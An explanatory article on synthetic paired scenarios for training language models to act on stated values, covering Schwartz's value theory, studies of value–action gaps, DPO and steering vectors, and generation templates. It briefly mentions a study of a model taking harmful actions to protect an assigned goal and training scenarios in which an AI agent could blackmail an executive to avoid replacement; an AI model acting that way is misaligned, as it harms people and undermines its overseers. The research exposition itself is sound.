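# Synthetic paired scenarios for training language models to act on stated values

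## Stated values, behaviour and the idea of paired scenarios

A paired scenario consists of two short texts written together, one upholding a named value and the other going against it, that are otherwise as similar as possible. Researchers use such pairs to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to behave as the value requires. The pairs are called synthetic because a language model writes them. This generating model may or may not be the one later trained on them.

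Suppose the value is honesty. A landlord asks an AI assistant to draft a message to a tenant who has had no heating for six days. The landlord forgot about the boiler and rang the plumber only this morning. On the supporting side of the pair, the draft apologises, admits that the call went out late and gives the plumber's arrival time. On the opposing side the draft is just as long and just as polite, gives the same arrival time, and blames the plumber for a week of delays. Training on the pair makes drafts of the first sort more likely and, with some methods, drafts of the second sort less likely. The hope is that the model picks up honesty in general and not a habit of apologising about boilers. Since situation, length and tone match, the pair offers little else to learn from. (An opposing side need not contain a lie. It can also neglect the value, or put a rival value first.)

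A language model can define a value and endorse it when asked, then give advice or take actions that go against it, and this training is meant to correct that.

### Professing a value, recommending it, acting on it

Most of the datasets borrow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines these values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide the life of a person or group. In a later summary, Schwartz (2022) adds that values carry feeling and serve as standards for judging what is good or bad, and that people rank them, so action depends on the trade-off between competing values. The training method does not depend on whether a model has feelings, but it does matter that values hold across situations. Someone who tells the truth only about boilers does not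 hold honesty as a value, and a model that has learned to do only that has not learned what the pair was meant to teach.

A *stated value* is a value, expressed in words, that behaviour is supposed to follow. It may appear in a prompt, a developer's specification or the model's own answers. *Value-conditioned behaviour* is behaviour that changes with the value the model is given. For example, a model should give different advice about a job offer when it is given the value "security" than when it is given "stimulation".

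Loose talk about a model's values conflates three kinds of behaviour. A model *professes* a value when it answers a direct question by agreeing with the value or ranking it highly. It *recommends* acting on the value when its advice to a user follows it. It *acts* on the value when its own conduct follows it, for instance in the email it sends or the tool it calls. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies that distinction to language models. But "revealed" covers both advice and action, which can also differ from each other.

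Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute with five frontier models. They first established which entities each model preferred, and two independent ways of asking gave highly consistent answers. All five models gave donation advice in line with those preferences and refused requests more often when a less preferred entity was involved. On a question-answering benchmark, two models were more accurate for preferred entities, by less than one percentage point, one showed the reverse and two showed no difference. On complex tasks that the models carried out as agents, the researchers found no effect of preference. The study tested preferences between entities, not values, but the same caution applies to values, because a model's advice may not predict its actions.

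### The Schwartz circle

In his original theory, Schwartz identifies ten values and arranges them in a circle by the motives behind them, so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict.

| Value | What it aims at | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
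| Hedonism | One's own pleasure | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
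| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | Self-transcendence |

In Schwartz's circle of values, openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz notes that people do pursue opposed values, but through separate acts at different times. Writers of paired scenarios can therefore use the circle to create value conflict scenarios, which are situations where two values support different actions. They can take two values from opposite sides and look for a decision that involves both, such as whether to claim sole credit for a colleague's idea (achievement against benevolence).

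Scenarios are harder to write for neighbouring values, because the circle is a continuum and the lines between values are partly a matter of convention. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues redrew those lines to give 19 values, for example by splitting self-direction into thought and action, and security into personal and societal. Data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the finer division. A text labelled as benevolence in one dataset might reasonably be labelled as universalism in another.

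### How far words and behaviour come apart

The value–action gap is social psychologists' term for the difference between the values people state and what they do. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, measured it in language models using pairs of actions. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or religion in the United States. For each setting and each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's work, a model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions. In separate tasks, seven models then stated how far they agreed with each value in each setting and chose between the two actions.

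The stated side and the chosen side differed in 14 to 19 per cent of 7,392 cases, depending on the model. These gaps are smaller than the paper's word "alarming" might suggest. The models agreed with a value in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of responses, and two unrelated sets of answers with that lean would differ in 32 to 42 per cent of cases. Results look worse on Shen and colleagues' main measure, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect), because it leaves out every case in which both answers favour the value, and so concentrates on the values a model rejects. The models scored between 0.18 and 0.56, where chance would give about 0.3.

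The direction of the mismatches is more informative than their number. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with a value and then picked the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite, agreeing with the value and then choosing against it in 903 of 1,106 mismatches. When 27 people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of the written actions, they judged 88 per cent correct, so a fair number of the mismatches could come from badly written options.

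*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses real dilemmas and also compares models with people. Its dataset, ValAct-15K, starts from 3,000 posts in which Reddit users ask for advice on work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. Two models wrote an action for each of the ten Schwartz values in every scenario, and the researchers sorted these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models answered the questions and filled in Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. Fifty-five people did the same, each with a sample of just over a hundred scenarios, and 47 of them passed the attention checks. The correlation between the values respondents reported and the values their choices expressed was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so by this test the models were not much less consistent than the people.

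In the same study, the ten models chose almost identically in the scenarios. Correlations between pairs of models were 0.99 to 1.00, while those between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues read this as a convergence of values, but the options offered may also contribute to the agreement. In their sample question, a separated parent is upset that a three-year-old will meet the other parent's new partner. One option is to propose a meeting to revisit what the parents had agreed; another is to use one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted. The first is better advice, however much one values power. If many questions are like this, the choices measure good sense as well as values, and we should expect them to correlate weakly with the questionnaire.

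Chatbots mostly write text rather than choose from a list, so Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had models write the advice themselves for 4,941 scenarios whose wording never mentions a value. Each model first rated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten values. It then wrote one reply directly and another after four steps of written reasoning. A *judge model*, a language model that labels or scores texts, marked which values each reply promoted. GPT-4o's replies matched its ratings with an F1 of 0.45 when it answered directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first. Random labels would score 0.30. Two smaller open models also did worse after reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better. Values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in the reply that followed.

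Two features of the design probably inflate this gap. First, a reply that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral on it, so a model whose stated values include encouraging five things scores lower when a short piece of advice covers only some of them. Second, the judge model agreed with human labels only moderately well (a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and two human annotators reached 0.75 to 0.81).

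The size of the gap between stated values and behaviour also depends heavily on how the questions are asked. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared 24 models' abstract rankings of 16 values with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When they let the models answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, which removed weak preferences, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below, because hardly any firm choices remained to rank. Sometimes a model's stated values also change when the same question is repeated. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four small models each question ten times. One model changed its answer at least once on every item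 of the Schwartz questionnaire, while another gave the same answer to each item all ten times.

However, a model's stated choices and its actions can agree closely when both concern the same concrete decision. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing harm. The model's one-word choice between keeping the goal and avoiding harm almost perfectly predicted its subsequent tool call. The large gaps appear between endorsing a value in the abstract and acting on it in a particular case, and paired scenarios supply particular cases.

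### From instructing a model to training it

Putting the value in the prompt is the obvious remedy, and it works fairly well with one value and clearly different options. When Huang and colleagues told four models to pick the option that best fitted a named value, the models picked the intended one 88.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell when the models were told to answer as a person who holds the value, with the largest average drop, 3.9 per cent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer lists of values work badly. When Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own ranking of 16 values as a standing instruction, the model's choices often matched the ranking less closely than they had without it.

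Instructions about manner seem especially weak. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an AI agent that helps people reflect, compared two deployments with different instructions. The agent kept only rules that one could grade from its output, and none about how to behave. One deployment told it to ask a single question at a time and the other did not, yet in both about 40 per cent of its turns stacked several questions. (The participants differed too, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

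In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers show the model a scenario with a good response and adjust its weights until it gives that sort of response more readily. SFT needs only the supporting side of each pair. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses both sides. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model called the reference model.

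A *steering vector* changes a model's output without changing its weights. Researchers run contrasting texts through the model, record the internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and use the difference between the two sides as a direction. Adding that direction to the activations while the model writes pushes its output towards one side. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of extracting such vectors in four open models. They found that the directions that change what a model reports about its risk-taking are largely separate from those that change what it does in a risky task. A vector made from pairs of texts that profess a value could therefore leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged.

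Paired scenarios grew out of a change in who supplies the comparisons used in training. Around 2022, developers typically paid people to read two responses from a model and mark the better one, then trained the model towards the marked responses. In December of that year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaced much of that labour with a short list of written principles. The model drafted an answer to a harmful request, criticised the draft against a principle and rewrote it, and the rewrites became training examples. In a second stage, the model produced two answers to the same request, and a model instead of a person picked the one that better fitted the principle. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Paired scenarios extend the model's role, since the generating model deliberately writes both the better and the worse version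 and often invents the situation too. Rakshit and colleagues object that Constitutional AI and its human-labelled predecessor both work on single responses and never check whether a model's reasoning agrees with what it then does. The same objection applies to paired scenarios unless they are written to include both the reasoning and the action.

Written pairs are appealing partly because they can cover situations that ordinary use rarely produces. Developers cannot wait for a few thousand real cases in which an AI agent could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, but a generating model can write them in an afternoon. Cost is another reason to use written pairs. The two models behind ValAct-15K wrote 60,000 actions, while Huang and colleagues spent about $1,300 to collect roughly 5,000 choices from 47 usable participants.

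The stronger reason to write both responses is control over how they differ. Two responses that a model happens to produce will differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else, so nobody can tell which difference the model learned from in training. A writer who makes both can in principle hold all of that fixed, but the generating model does not always follow its instructions. Two experts asked to find the action written for a given value in 50 ValAct-15K questions succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, nearly 9 per cent of written actions would not be recognisable as expressing the value on their label.

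## Kinds of supporting and opposing pair, and the prompts that produce them

The contrast between the two sides of a pair depends on what developers ask the generating model to write. The published prompts fall into four kinds. This section compares them using one case, in which an employee finds an error in a report already sent to a client and the value is honesty.

| Kind of pair | What the two sides share | Supporting side | Opposing side |
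|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting answers | A question: "I've found a mistake in a report we sent to a client. What should I do?" | "Tell the client today and send a corrected copy." | "Leave it unless the client asks." |
| Contrasting actions | A scene: on a Friday afternoon, an employee notices that the cost table in last week's report is wrong | "I ring the client and explain which figures are wrong." | "I correct our own copy and leave the client's as it is." |
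| Opposite instructions | The question from the first row, put to the model twice | The reply after an instruction to be honest | The reply after an instruction to be dishonest |
| Dilemma | The same scene, but the error is a colleague's, and the colleague has asked for until Monday to tell the client in person | Tell the client now (honesty) | Wait until Monday (loyalty) |

For pairs of contrasting answers or contrasting actions, the prompt specifies whether the generating model should write the supporting or the opposing side. For pairs made with opposite instructions, the model answers the same question once under each instruction, and the instruction determines the answer's label. In a dilemma, neither side is plainly wrong, and which one counts as supporting depends on the value the developer wants to train.

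### What "opposing" can mean

An opposing side can leave the value out, violate it, or put another value above it. If the employee asks for advice, a reply that explains how to repair the faulty formula but never mentions the client leaves honesty out. Suggesting that the employee tell the client the figures were always provisional violates honesty, and suggesting that the employee give the colleague until Monday puts loyalty above it. All three replies are less honest than "ring the client today", but a model would learn something different from each.

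When the value is merely absent from the opposing side, the model learns to recognize when it is at stake, which here means recognizing that a client ought to hear about the error. The examples contain no lies, so the model learns little about avoiding them. In the extreme case, it learns only to recognize what a text is about. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 400 sentences about each of ten values and, for each value, 400 sentences unrelated to it. For patriotism, the supporting side includes a sentence on how it unites a diverse population, and the opposing side includes one about wildflowers and children playing by a pond. The prompt allows any view of patriotism, so a sentence attacking it would also be placed on the supporting side.

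Zhang and colleagues had models explain the sentences in their own words and derived a steering vector for each value from the explanations. Even with this crude contrast, the vectors shifted which of two actions the model picked in six open models. They also made the models interpret values more broadly. With the courage vector added, Qwen3-8B judged a passage relevant to courage even though the passage describes a scientist acting out of ego, not courage.

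A violation gives a stronger signal, but a text that violates one value usually violates others too. Telling the client a false story, for example, is dishonest, but also irresponsible and against most companies' rules. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to behave well in general, which is useful but does not meet the aim of a developer who wanted to train honesty in particular.

When the opposing response puts another value above the target, the model learns an order of priority, in this case honesty before loyalty. These pairs suit value-conditioned behaviour because a developer can swap the labels and train the opposite priority on the same two texts. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses its dilemmas in roughly this way, with the side that expresses a value as the positive example for it and the other side as the negative one. But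 every rejected response in the honesty set is a loyal one, so the model may also learn disloyalty.

Developers seldom specify which of these they want. Words such as "unfaithful", "suppress" and "opposite" fit more than one kind, and the generating model does not always produce the same one.

### Contrasting answers

Many organisations already have a document that sets out their values. *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) turned two such documents into training data with no human writing or labelling. One was IBM's business conduct guidelines, 46 pages on matters such as conflicts of interest and harassment. The other was the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A parsing tool cut the guidelines into 78 chunks and the declaration into 38, and the language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the rest of the training data.

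The model first wrote ordinary questions about each chunk and answered them from the chunk alone. This produced 123,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the guidelines and 64,000 for the declaration. For the pairs, the model checked whether each chunk contained any information about values, and the pipeline dropped those that didn't. The model then wrote questions about each remaining chunk, each with one answer that follows from the chunk and one that contradicts it. This produced 164,000 pairs for the guidelines and 76,000 for the declaration, which is at least 2,000 per chunk. Padhi and colleagues remark that varied, high-quality pairs are hard to get even from a strong model, and 2,000 questions about half a page of text must overlap a good deal.

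The template for the pairs has three slots:

- **Passage:** the chunk itself.
- **Keyword:** what the questions should test, which is "policies" for the guidelines and "rights" for the declaration.
- **Number:** how many examples to write at once. Padhi and colleagues used five and warn that much higher numbers lead to invented or malformed output.

The rules require good grammar, clear and human-sounding questions, relevance to the passage, variety, and both answers for every question. The output is one line of JSON per example, with fields for the question, the faithful answer and the unfaithful answer. No rule requires the two answers to match in length or tone.

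The template also has no slot for a value, so the supporting answer is whatever agrees with the passage. The employee's pair teaches honesty if the guidelines require staff to correct errors with clients promptly, but if they allow only account managers to contact clients, the same template produces a pair in which ringing the client is the wrong answer. The template also describes the opposing answer as "unfaithful, incorrect and contradicting", which doesn't distinguish breaking a value from getting a fact wrong. A model could do well on such pairs by learning the company's procedures.

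Padhi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the ordinary questions with SFT and then on the pairs with DPO. A judge model compared answers from five systems, two at a time, for faithfulness and relevance to the value. On the guidelines, the average win rate rose from 0.603 after SFT to 0.615 after DPO. On the declaration, it fell from 0.649 to 0.640. Both changes are well within the error ranges of 0.06 to 0.07, although the paper describes the DPO model as best on every metric. When the judge compared the two declaration models directly, the answer shown first tended to win. The SFT model won 56 per cent of the time from first position, and the DPO model won 53 per cent.

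One test question concerns a colleague who keeps reporting incomplete hours on a client project. Both models' advice is to notify the manager and IBM's lawyers promptly. The DPO model adds a warning about legal penalties and a reminder not to guess. Nearly all of the measured gain over a model trained on the raw documents (0.524 and 0.497) came from the ordinary questions and answers. The pairs may not have changed the model much because the learning rate for DPO was a hundredth of the rate for SFT. This is an early result on a small model, and it doesn't show that such pairs are useless.

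A newer template, in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), does name its target concept, and also has a slot for a question. The generating model writes an answer that clearly shows the concept, then rewrites it to show the opposite with as few changes as possible. The opening, length and sentence structure stay the same, and only the phrases that show the concept change.

Choosing the opposite is then the difficult part. In the template's examples, the opposite of pride is insecurity and the opposite of empathy is clinical coldness. The opposite of creativity is rigid compliance, and the question paired with it is "List the safety protocols for astronauts." Most people would want rigid compliance there, and a developer who trained on that pair would be teaching the model to improvise with safety rules. Many of the Schwartz values, unlike honesty, have no obvious opposite,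 and for some, such as self-direction, the natural opposite is another value on the list.

### Contrasting actions

Good advice does not guarantee good conduct, so some datasets pair actions instead of answers. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, built theirs to measure how training on one value affects others, and also trained models on it. They reused the countries, topics and values of Shen, Clark and Mitra's dataset on the value–action gap, but had the generating model write a concrete scene first. There are two scenes for each country and topic, or 264 in total. For every scene and every value, the model then wrote a pair of opposed actions, as in the earlier dataset:

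264 scenes × 56 values × 2 = 29,568 actions.

The paper sometimes calls these 29,568 scenarios, but the number of distinct situations is 264.

The scene template has slots for a country, a topic and a worked example. The scene must be at most 120 words long and contain concrete roles or institutions and several competing pressures. It must not include a request for a decision or imply that one course of action is right. A scene for the employee could therefore mention that the cost table is wrong and that the client's board meets on Monday, but not that the employee feels guilty.

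The action template has slots for the scene, the polarity (express or suppress) and the value with a short definition. The output is one first-person sentence of up to 50 words that describes something the speaker does, not a belief or opinion. "Honest" is among the 56 values, so filling in the slots is enough to produce the employee's pair.

In the published example, a stay-at-home father in an American suburb is making pancakes while his wife gets ready for work. In the action that expresses hedonism, he pours on plenty of maple syrup and savours the smell. In the action that suppresses it, he makes the children's pancakes instead of the coffee he is craving. The second action suppresses hedonism by putting the children ahead of the father's own pleasure, so a model trained towards hedonism on this pair would also learn to put the children second.

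Chen and Shen used automatic search to tune the scene prompt while holding the action prompt fixed, then froze the scene prompt and tuned the action prompt. If both had changed together, the search might have settled on scenes that make the actions easy to write, and the prompts might have produced any link between values in the results. Two judge models scored the candidates. Scene prompts scored higher when the search could include worked examples (95 versus 91), while action prompts scored higher without them (92 versus 88). The tuning used only four combinations of country and topic and, for the actions, 32 cases built from four values, which did not include honesty.

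Human raters gave lower marks. Chen and Shen recruited 27 annotators with the relevant cultural backgrounds to rate 54 sampled items on five-point scales, with three people rating each item. The actions averaged 4.20 for expressing the intended value and 4.30 for harmlessness. The scenes averaged 3.77 for realism, 3.60 for allowing several reasonable actions, 3.24 for cultural grounding and 2.97 for normative neutrality (not pushing the reader towards a "right" action). On cultural grounding and normative neutrality, the three raters all took different positions in a third of cases.

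The automatic judges probably missed the problem with neutrality because the score counted a scene as neutral towards a value if both an expressing and a suppressing action were plausible in it. But a scene can make a lie plausible and still make it clear that lying is wrong. If a training scene already points to ringing the client, a model can choose the supporting side by following that hint, and may not choose it when the hint is missing.

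### Opposite instructions

A developer can also create the contrast through instructions instead of writing the pairs. In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) took about 40,000 conversations and had a model write the assistant's next reply twice. Just before each reply they inserted a short description in parentheses, such as "helpful, honest, inoffensive response" for one and "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response" for the other. They wrote 16 pairs of these phrases for harmlessness and drew one pair at random each time. The reply to the positive phrase automatically counts as the better one, so nobody has to compare the two.

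Only the description slot differs at that point, and Yang and colleagues give two rules for filling it. The positive phrase should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired attribute, and the two phrases should look as similar as possible, so that the replies differ in little else. They advise developers to prioritize similarity, because the method amplifies even small hints. To sharpen the contrast, they also labelled the assistant's earlier turns with the opposite description, so that an "honest" reply follows turns labelled dishonest.

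Labels made this way are easy to produce but often inaccurate. Yang and colleagues trained a preference model on the pairs to score replies during reinforcement learning. On harmlessness, it agreed with human choices 52.4 per cent of the time when a 7-billion-parameter model had written the replies, and 55.9 per cent when a 30-billion-parameter model had. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With labels from a judging model, as in Constitutional AI, agreement was only 35.6 and 45.7 per cent, respectively.

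As models improve, labelling replies by the instructions that produced them loses some of its advantage over having a model judge them. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping their contrasting replies but having the model relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the system trained on the original labels in 86 per cent of harmlessness comparisons at the smaller model size, but in only 55 per cent at the larger. On story outlines, the system trained on the larger model's new labels won. Today's generating models are far stronger than either, so there is now less reason to label by instruction instead of using a judge.

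The experiments also showed that a model readily learns from whatever else the phrases contain. When the phrases mentioned politeness, the model learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so Yang and colleagues removed many of those mentions. When the phrases concerned only harmlessness, the model often produced replies that were harmless but unrelated to the conversation. Honesty appears in only two of the 16 phrases, each time alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. A pair built from those two phrases would contrast an honest, helpful and inoffensive reply to the employee with a dishonest, useless and offensive one, and the model could learn any of those differences.

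Nor does an instruction to be honest guarantee the more honest reply. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, therefore scored each pair afterwards, using the same two instructions. Adapted to honesty, the score for a supporting reply a₁ and an opposing reply a₂ to a question q is

R = log [P(a₁ | honest, q) / P(a₁ | dishonest, q)] − log [P(a₂ | honest, q) / P(a₂ | dishonest, q)]

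Each ratio measures how much more likely the model is to write that reply under the honest instruction than under the dishonest one. Suppose "tell the client" is four times as likely under the honest instruction, and "leave it" is half as likely. Then R is log 8, or about 2.1. If the instruction makes no difference to either reply, R is zero and the pair has no usable contrast. A negative R suggests the labels are swapped.

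Liu and colleagues built the score R into DPO as a margin, so that training pushes the two replies further apart when the contrast is clear. In GPT-4's comparisons on a safety dataset, the model trained with R beat one trained without it 30 per cent of the time, lost 17 per cent of the time and tied otherwise. Liu and colleagues' two instructions are worded quite differently, which breaks Yang and colleagues' rule about similarity. One tells the model that it follows strict ethical guidelines, and the other tells it that it can generate any kind of content.

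Even instructions that name individual values may not separate them. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses workplace scenarios, each tagged with the relevant values from a set of 21 organisational values, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation. The user always asks for the appropriate course of action and a brief reason. The system prompt lists the values and, depending on the version, tells the model to uphold all of them or to violate all of them. A stricter version adds definitions and requires the reply to address every value.

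Mittal and colleagues computed a steering vector for each value from these pairs, and the vectors were almost the same. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.94 across three small models, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 means a right angle. The design partly forces this result, since a single pair breaks several values at once and contributes to the vector for each of them. But vectors from scenarios written for one value at a time also lined up with a general direction from breaking rules to following them. (Those scenarios were not perfectly targeted. Two annotators checked 20 of them, and both found the assigned value relevant to the central decision in 14.)

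To fix this, Mittal and colleagues changed the opposing prompt so that it leaves out one value and still tells the model to uphold the others. The opposing reply then only has to fail to honour that value. They kept a pair only if a judge model found that the supporting reply complied with the target value, the opposing reply did not, and both complied with at least half of the other values. The average overlap between the vectors, ignoring sign, fell to between 0.09 and 0.45, but only 384 to 803 of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs per model passed the filter. Many of the others probably failed because the model upheld the missing value anyway. All three models complied with integrity more than 92 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned no values, so removing the word from a list will rarely produce a dishonest reply.

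The vectors were more distinct but did not give separate control over each value. When Mittal and colleagues steered towards one value at a time, compliance with that value fell on average in two of the three models. A combined vector did better when used with a prompt that listed the relevant values. For Phi-3.5-mini, the share of scenarios in which the reply complied with all of them rose from 60.5 to 72.6 per cent. The other two models gained two to three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Pairs that omit a value therefore look better than pairs that violate every value, but on this evidence they do not isolate honesty.

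### Dilemmas

Dilemma templates usually have two value slots. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) takes its values from the writer Rushworth Kidder, who sorted hard choices into truth against loyalty, individual against community, short term against long term, and justice against mercy. Its dilemmas were built to test models, but the template would work equally well for training.

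Yuan and colleagues first prompted for dilemmas from any area of life, which gave them a list of 23 domains, including healthcare, sports and law enforcement. A second prompt has slots for a domain and the two values. Its output fields are the scenario, an explanation of the conflict, an action that follows each value, and one good and one bad consequence of each action. It requires rich detail, actions that name who is acting, and a scenario that neither uses words related to the two values nor explains the dilemma. With "workplace", "truth" and "loyalty" in the slots, a typical result would be the scenario of the employee and the colleague who wants until Monday.

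GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet each wrote ten dilemmas for every domain and pair of values, 1,840 in total. Yuan and colleagues kept the 1,730 that had the right format and an explanation mentioning both values. This check was light, and some of the published examples are poor. In the example for truth against loyalty, a woman who has found out that her brother is cheating on his wife is torn between telling her sister-in-law "the truth" and protecting him. The phrase "the truth" breaks the rule about value words, and her truthful option, urging her brother to confess, is also fairly loyal. The example for individual against community concerns a conservationist who could report illegal logging that employs local people, but it involves no individual's rights.

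The two sides are not always equally defensible either. In the example for short term against long term, one option is to take the time to ensure quality and security, while the other describes a developer who "cuts corners". The models that answered consistently enough to analyse chose the long term in 84 per cent of cases and truth over loyalty in 93 per cent. Some of this preference must reflect how the options sound. Training on pairs that favour truth would mostly teach models what they already do, so pairs that favour loyalty would teach them more, but the loyal option in the truth and loyalty example is to keep quiet about an affair.

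Zhang and colleagues' template for choices between two behaviours has slots for one value and a story length. It requires an everyday situation with clear relationships between the people, a question, and two conflicting behaviours. Both behaviours must be reasonable, and neither may have obvious negative moral or emotional connotations, which rules out wording such as "cuts corners".

This template is weak because it lets the second behaviour reflect "other values or non-value-related factors". In the employee's case, the generating model could write that the employee waits until Monday out of loyalty to the colleague, or because the client's office is closed for the weekend. If the office is closed, waiting is no less honest than calling immediately, and a model trained to prefer the immediate call learns only to hurry. A developer who wants to teach a priority would do better to name the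 rival value in a slot, as Yuan and colleagues do, and to add Zhang and colleagues' rule about connotations. The options also need shuffling before training, because the template always puts the target value in option A.

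## Making the two sides differ only in the value

A model trained on pairs can learn from any consistent difference between the supporting and opposing sides, intended or not. If the honest replies in a dataset are mostly about money and the dishonest ones mostly about friendship, the model can tell them apart without learning anything about honesty. Length, tone and general good behaviour can mislead it in the same way. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering vectors, adds syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing to the list. A vector computed from texts that differ in these ways may encode those differences instead of the intended concept.

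*Context control* means keeping everything unrelated to the value the same on both sides. Topic is the easiest to control. General good behaviour is much harder to control, because a reply that violates a value is usually worse in other ways.

### Edited reviews and contrast sets

Researchers worked on this problem in text classification before anyone wrote paired scenarios about values. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, studied classifiers that decide whether a film review is positive or negative. In their 1,707 training reviews, "romantic" tended to appear in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, so a classifier could do fairly well by recognising the genre. They paid crowd workers to reverse each review's verdict while keeping the review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Nobody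 had to list the misleading words in advance. Workers had no reason to change "horror", so it appeared in both the negative and positive versions of a review and stopped predicting the verdict.

A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3 per cent of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7 per cent of rewritten ones, where guessing would give 50. After training on both kinds, it scored about 82 per cent on the originals and 92 per cent on the rewritten ones. Doubling the number of original reviews instead gave 80.4 and 59.6 per cent, so the gain did not come from extra data alone. BERT, a larger model already trained on a great deal of other text, scored only five points lower on rewritten reviews than on originals, even before rewritten reviews were added to its training.

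Even careful rewriting leaves traces that a model can detect. BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3 per cent of the time. This did little harm in the review data because workers rewrote both positive and negative reviews. But if a model always writes the supporting side first and then rewrites it into the opposing side, only the opposing side will carry these traces, so they will predict the label. Developers could avoid this by producing half of the pairs in the other order.

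Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the same principle to testing. For ten existing datasets, experts made small edits to test items, usually changing the right answer, for example by turning "two" dogs into "three" in a caption. A model passes a *contrast set* only if it answers every version of the item correctly. Models performed up to 25 per cent worse on the edited items than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues point out that failing a contrast set is much more informative than passing one, because the edits never cover every case. They also kept contrast sets out of the training data, since a model could learn new shortcuts from them. For the same reason, a model trained on paired scenarios should be tested on pairs from a different template.

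### Topic

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports topic differences in texts that GPT-4o wrote about the ten Schwartz values. The texts were for ConVA, the paper's method for computing and applying steering vectors. The straightforward approach used two separate requests per value, one for 100 sentences promoting it and one for 100 resisting it.

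For "security", the promoting sentences tended to be about computers and money. Their most frequent words included "online", "digital" and "financial", while those of the resisting sentences included "social", "individual" and "policies". Of the 25 most frequent words on each side, 22 were unique to that side. A vector computed from these sentences would partly push a model towards talking about cybersecurity.

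Jin and colleagues therefore built the pairs together:

1. GPT-4o writes 25 supporting texts from each of four prompts, which ask for first-person sentences, first-person questions, third-person sentences or third-person questions. The prompts call for varied themes and suggest showing the value through what characters do, say and decide.
2. GPT-4o rewrites each text so that the character does the opposite, keeping the grammar and sentence structure as close as possible. This gives 100 pairs per value.
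3. The researchers run the texts through the model they want to steer and record its activations.
4. At each layer, they train a linear classifier to tell the supporting activations from the opposing ones. Its weights supply the steering vector.

A pair of scenarios about security might be "I saved three months' wages before leaving my job, because I wanted to know that the rent was covered" and "I spent three months' wages before leaving my job, because I wanted to see what would happen." Both mention wages and a job, so neither topic identifies the side. The rewriting prompt also includes an instruction to justify the character's behaviour and not imply that it is wrong. This controls for tone, since a model could otherwise learn to detect disapproval.

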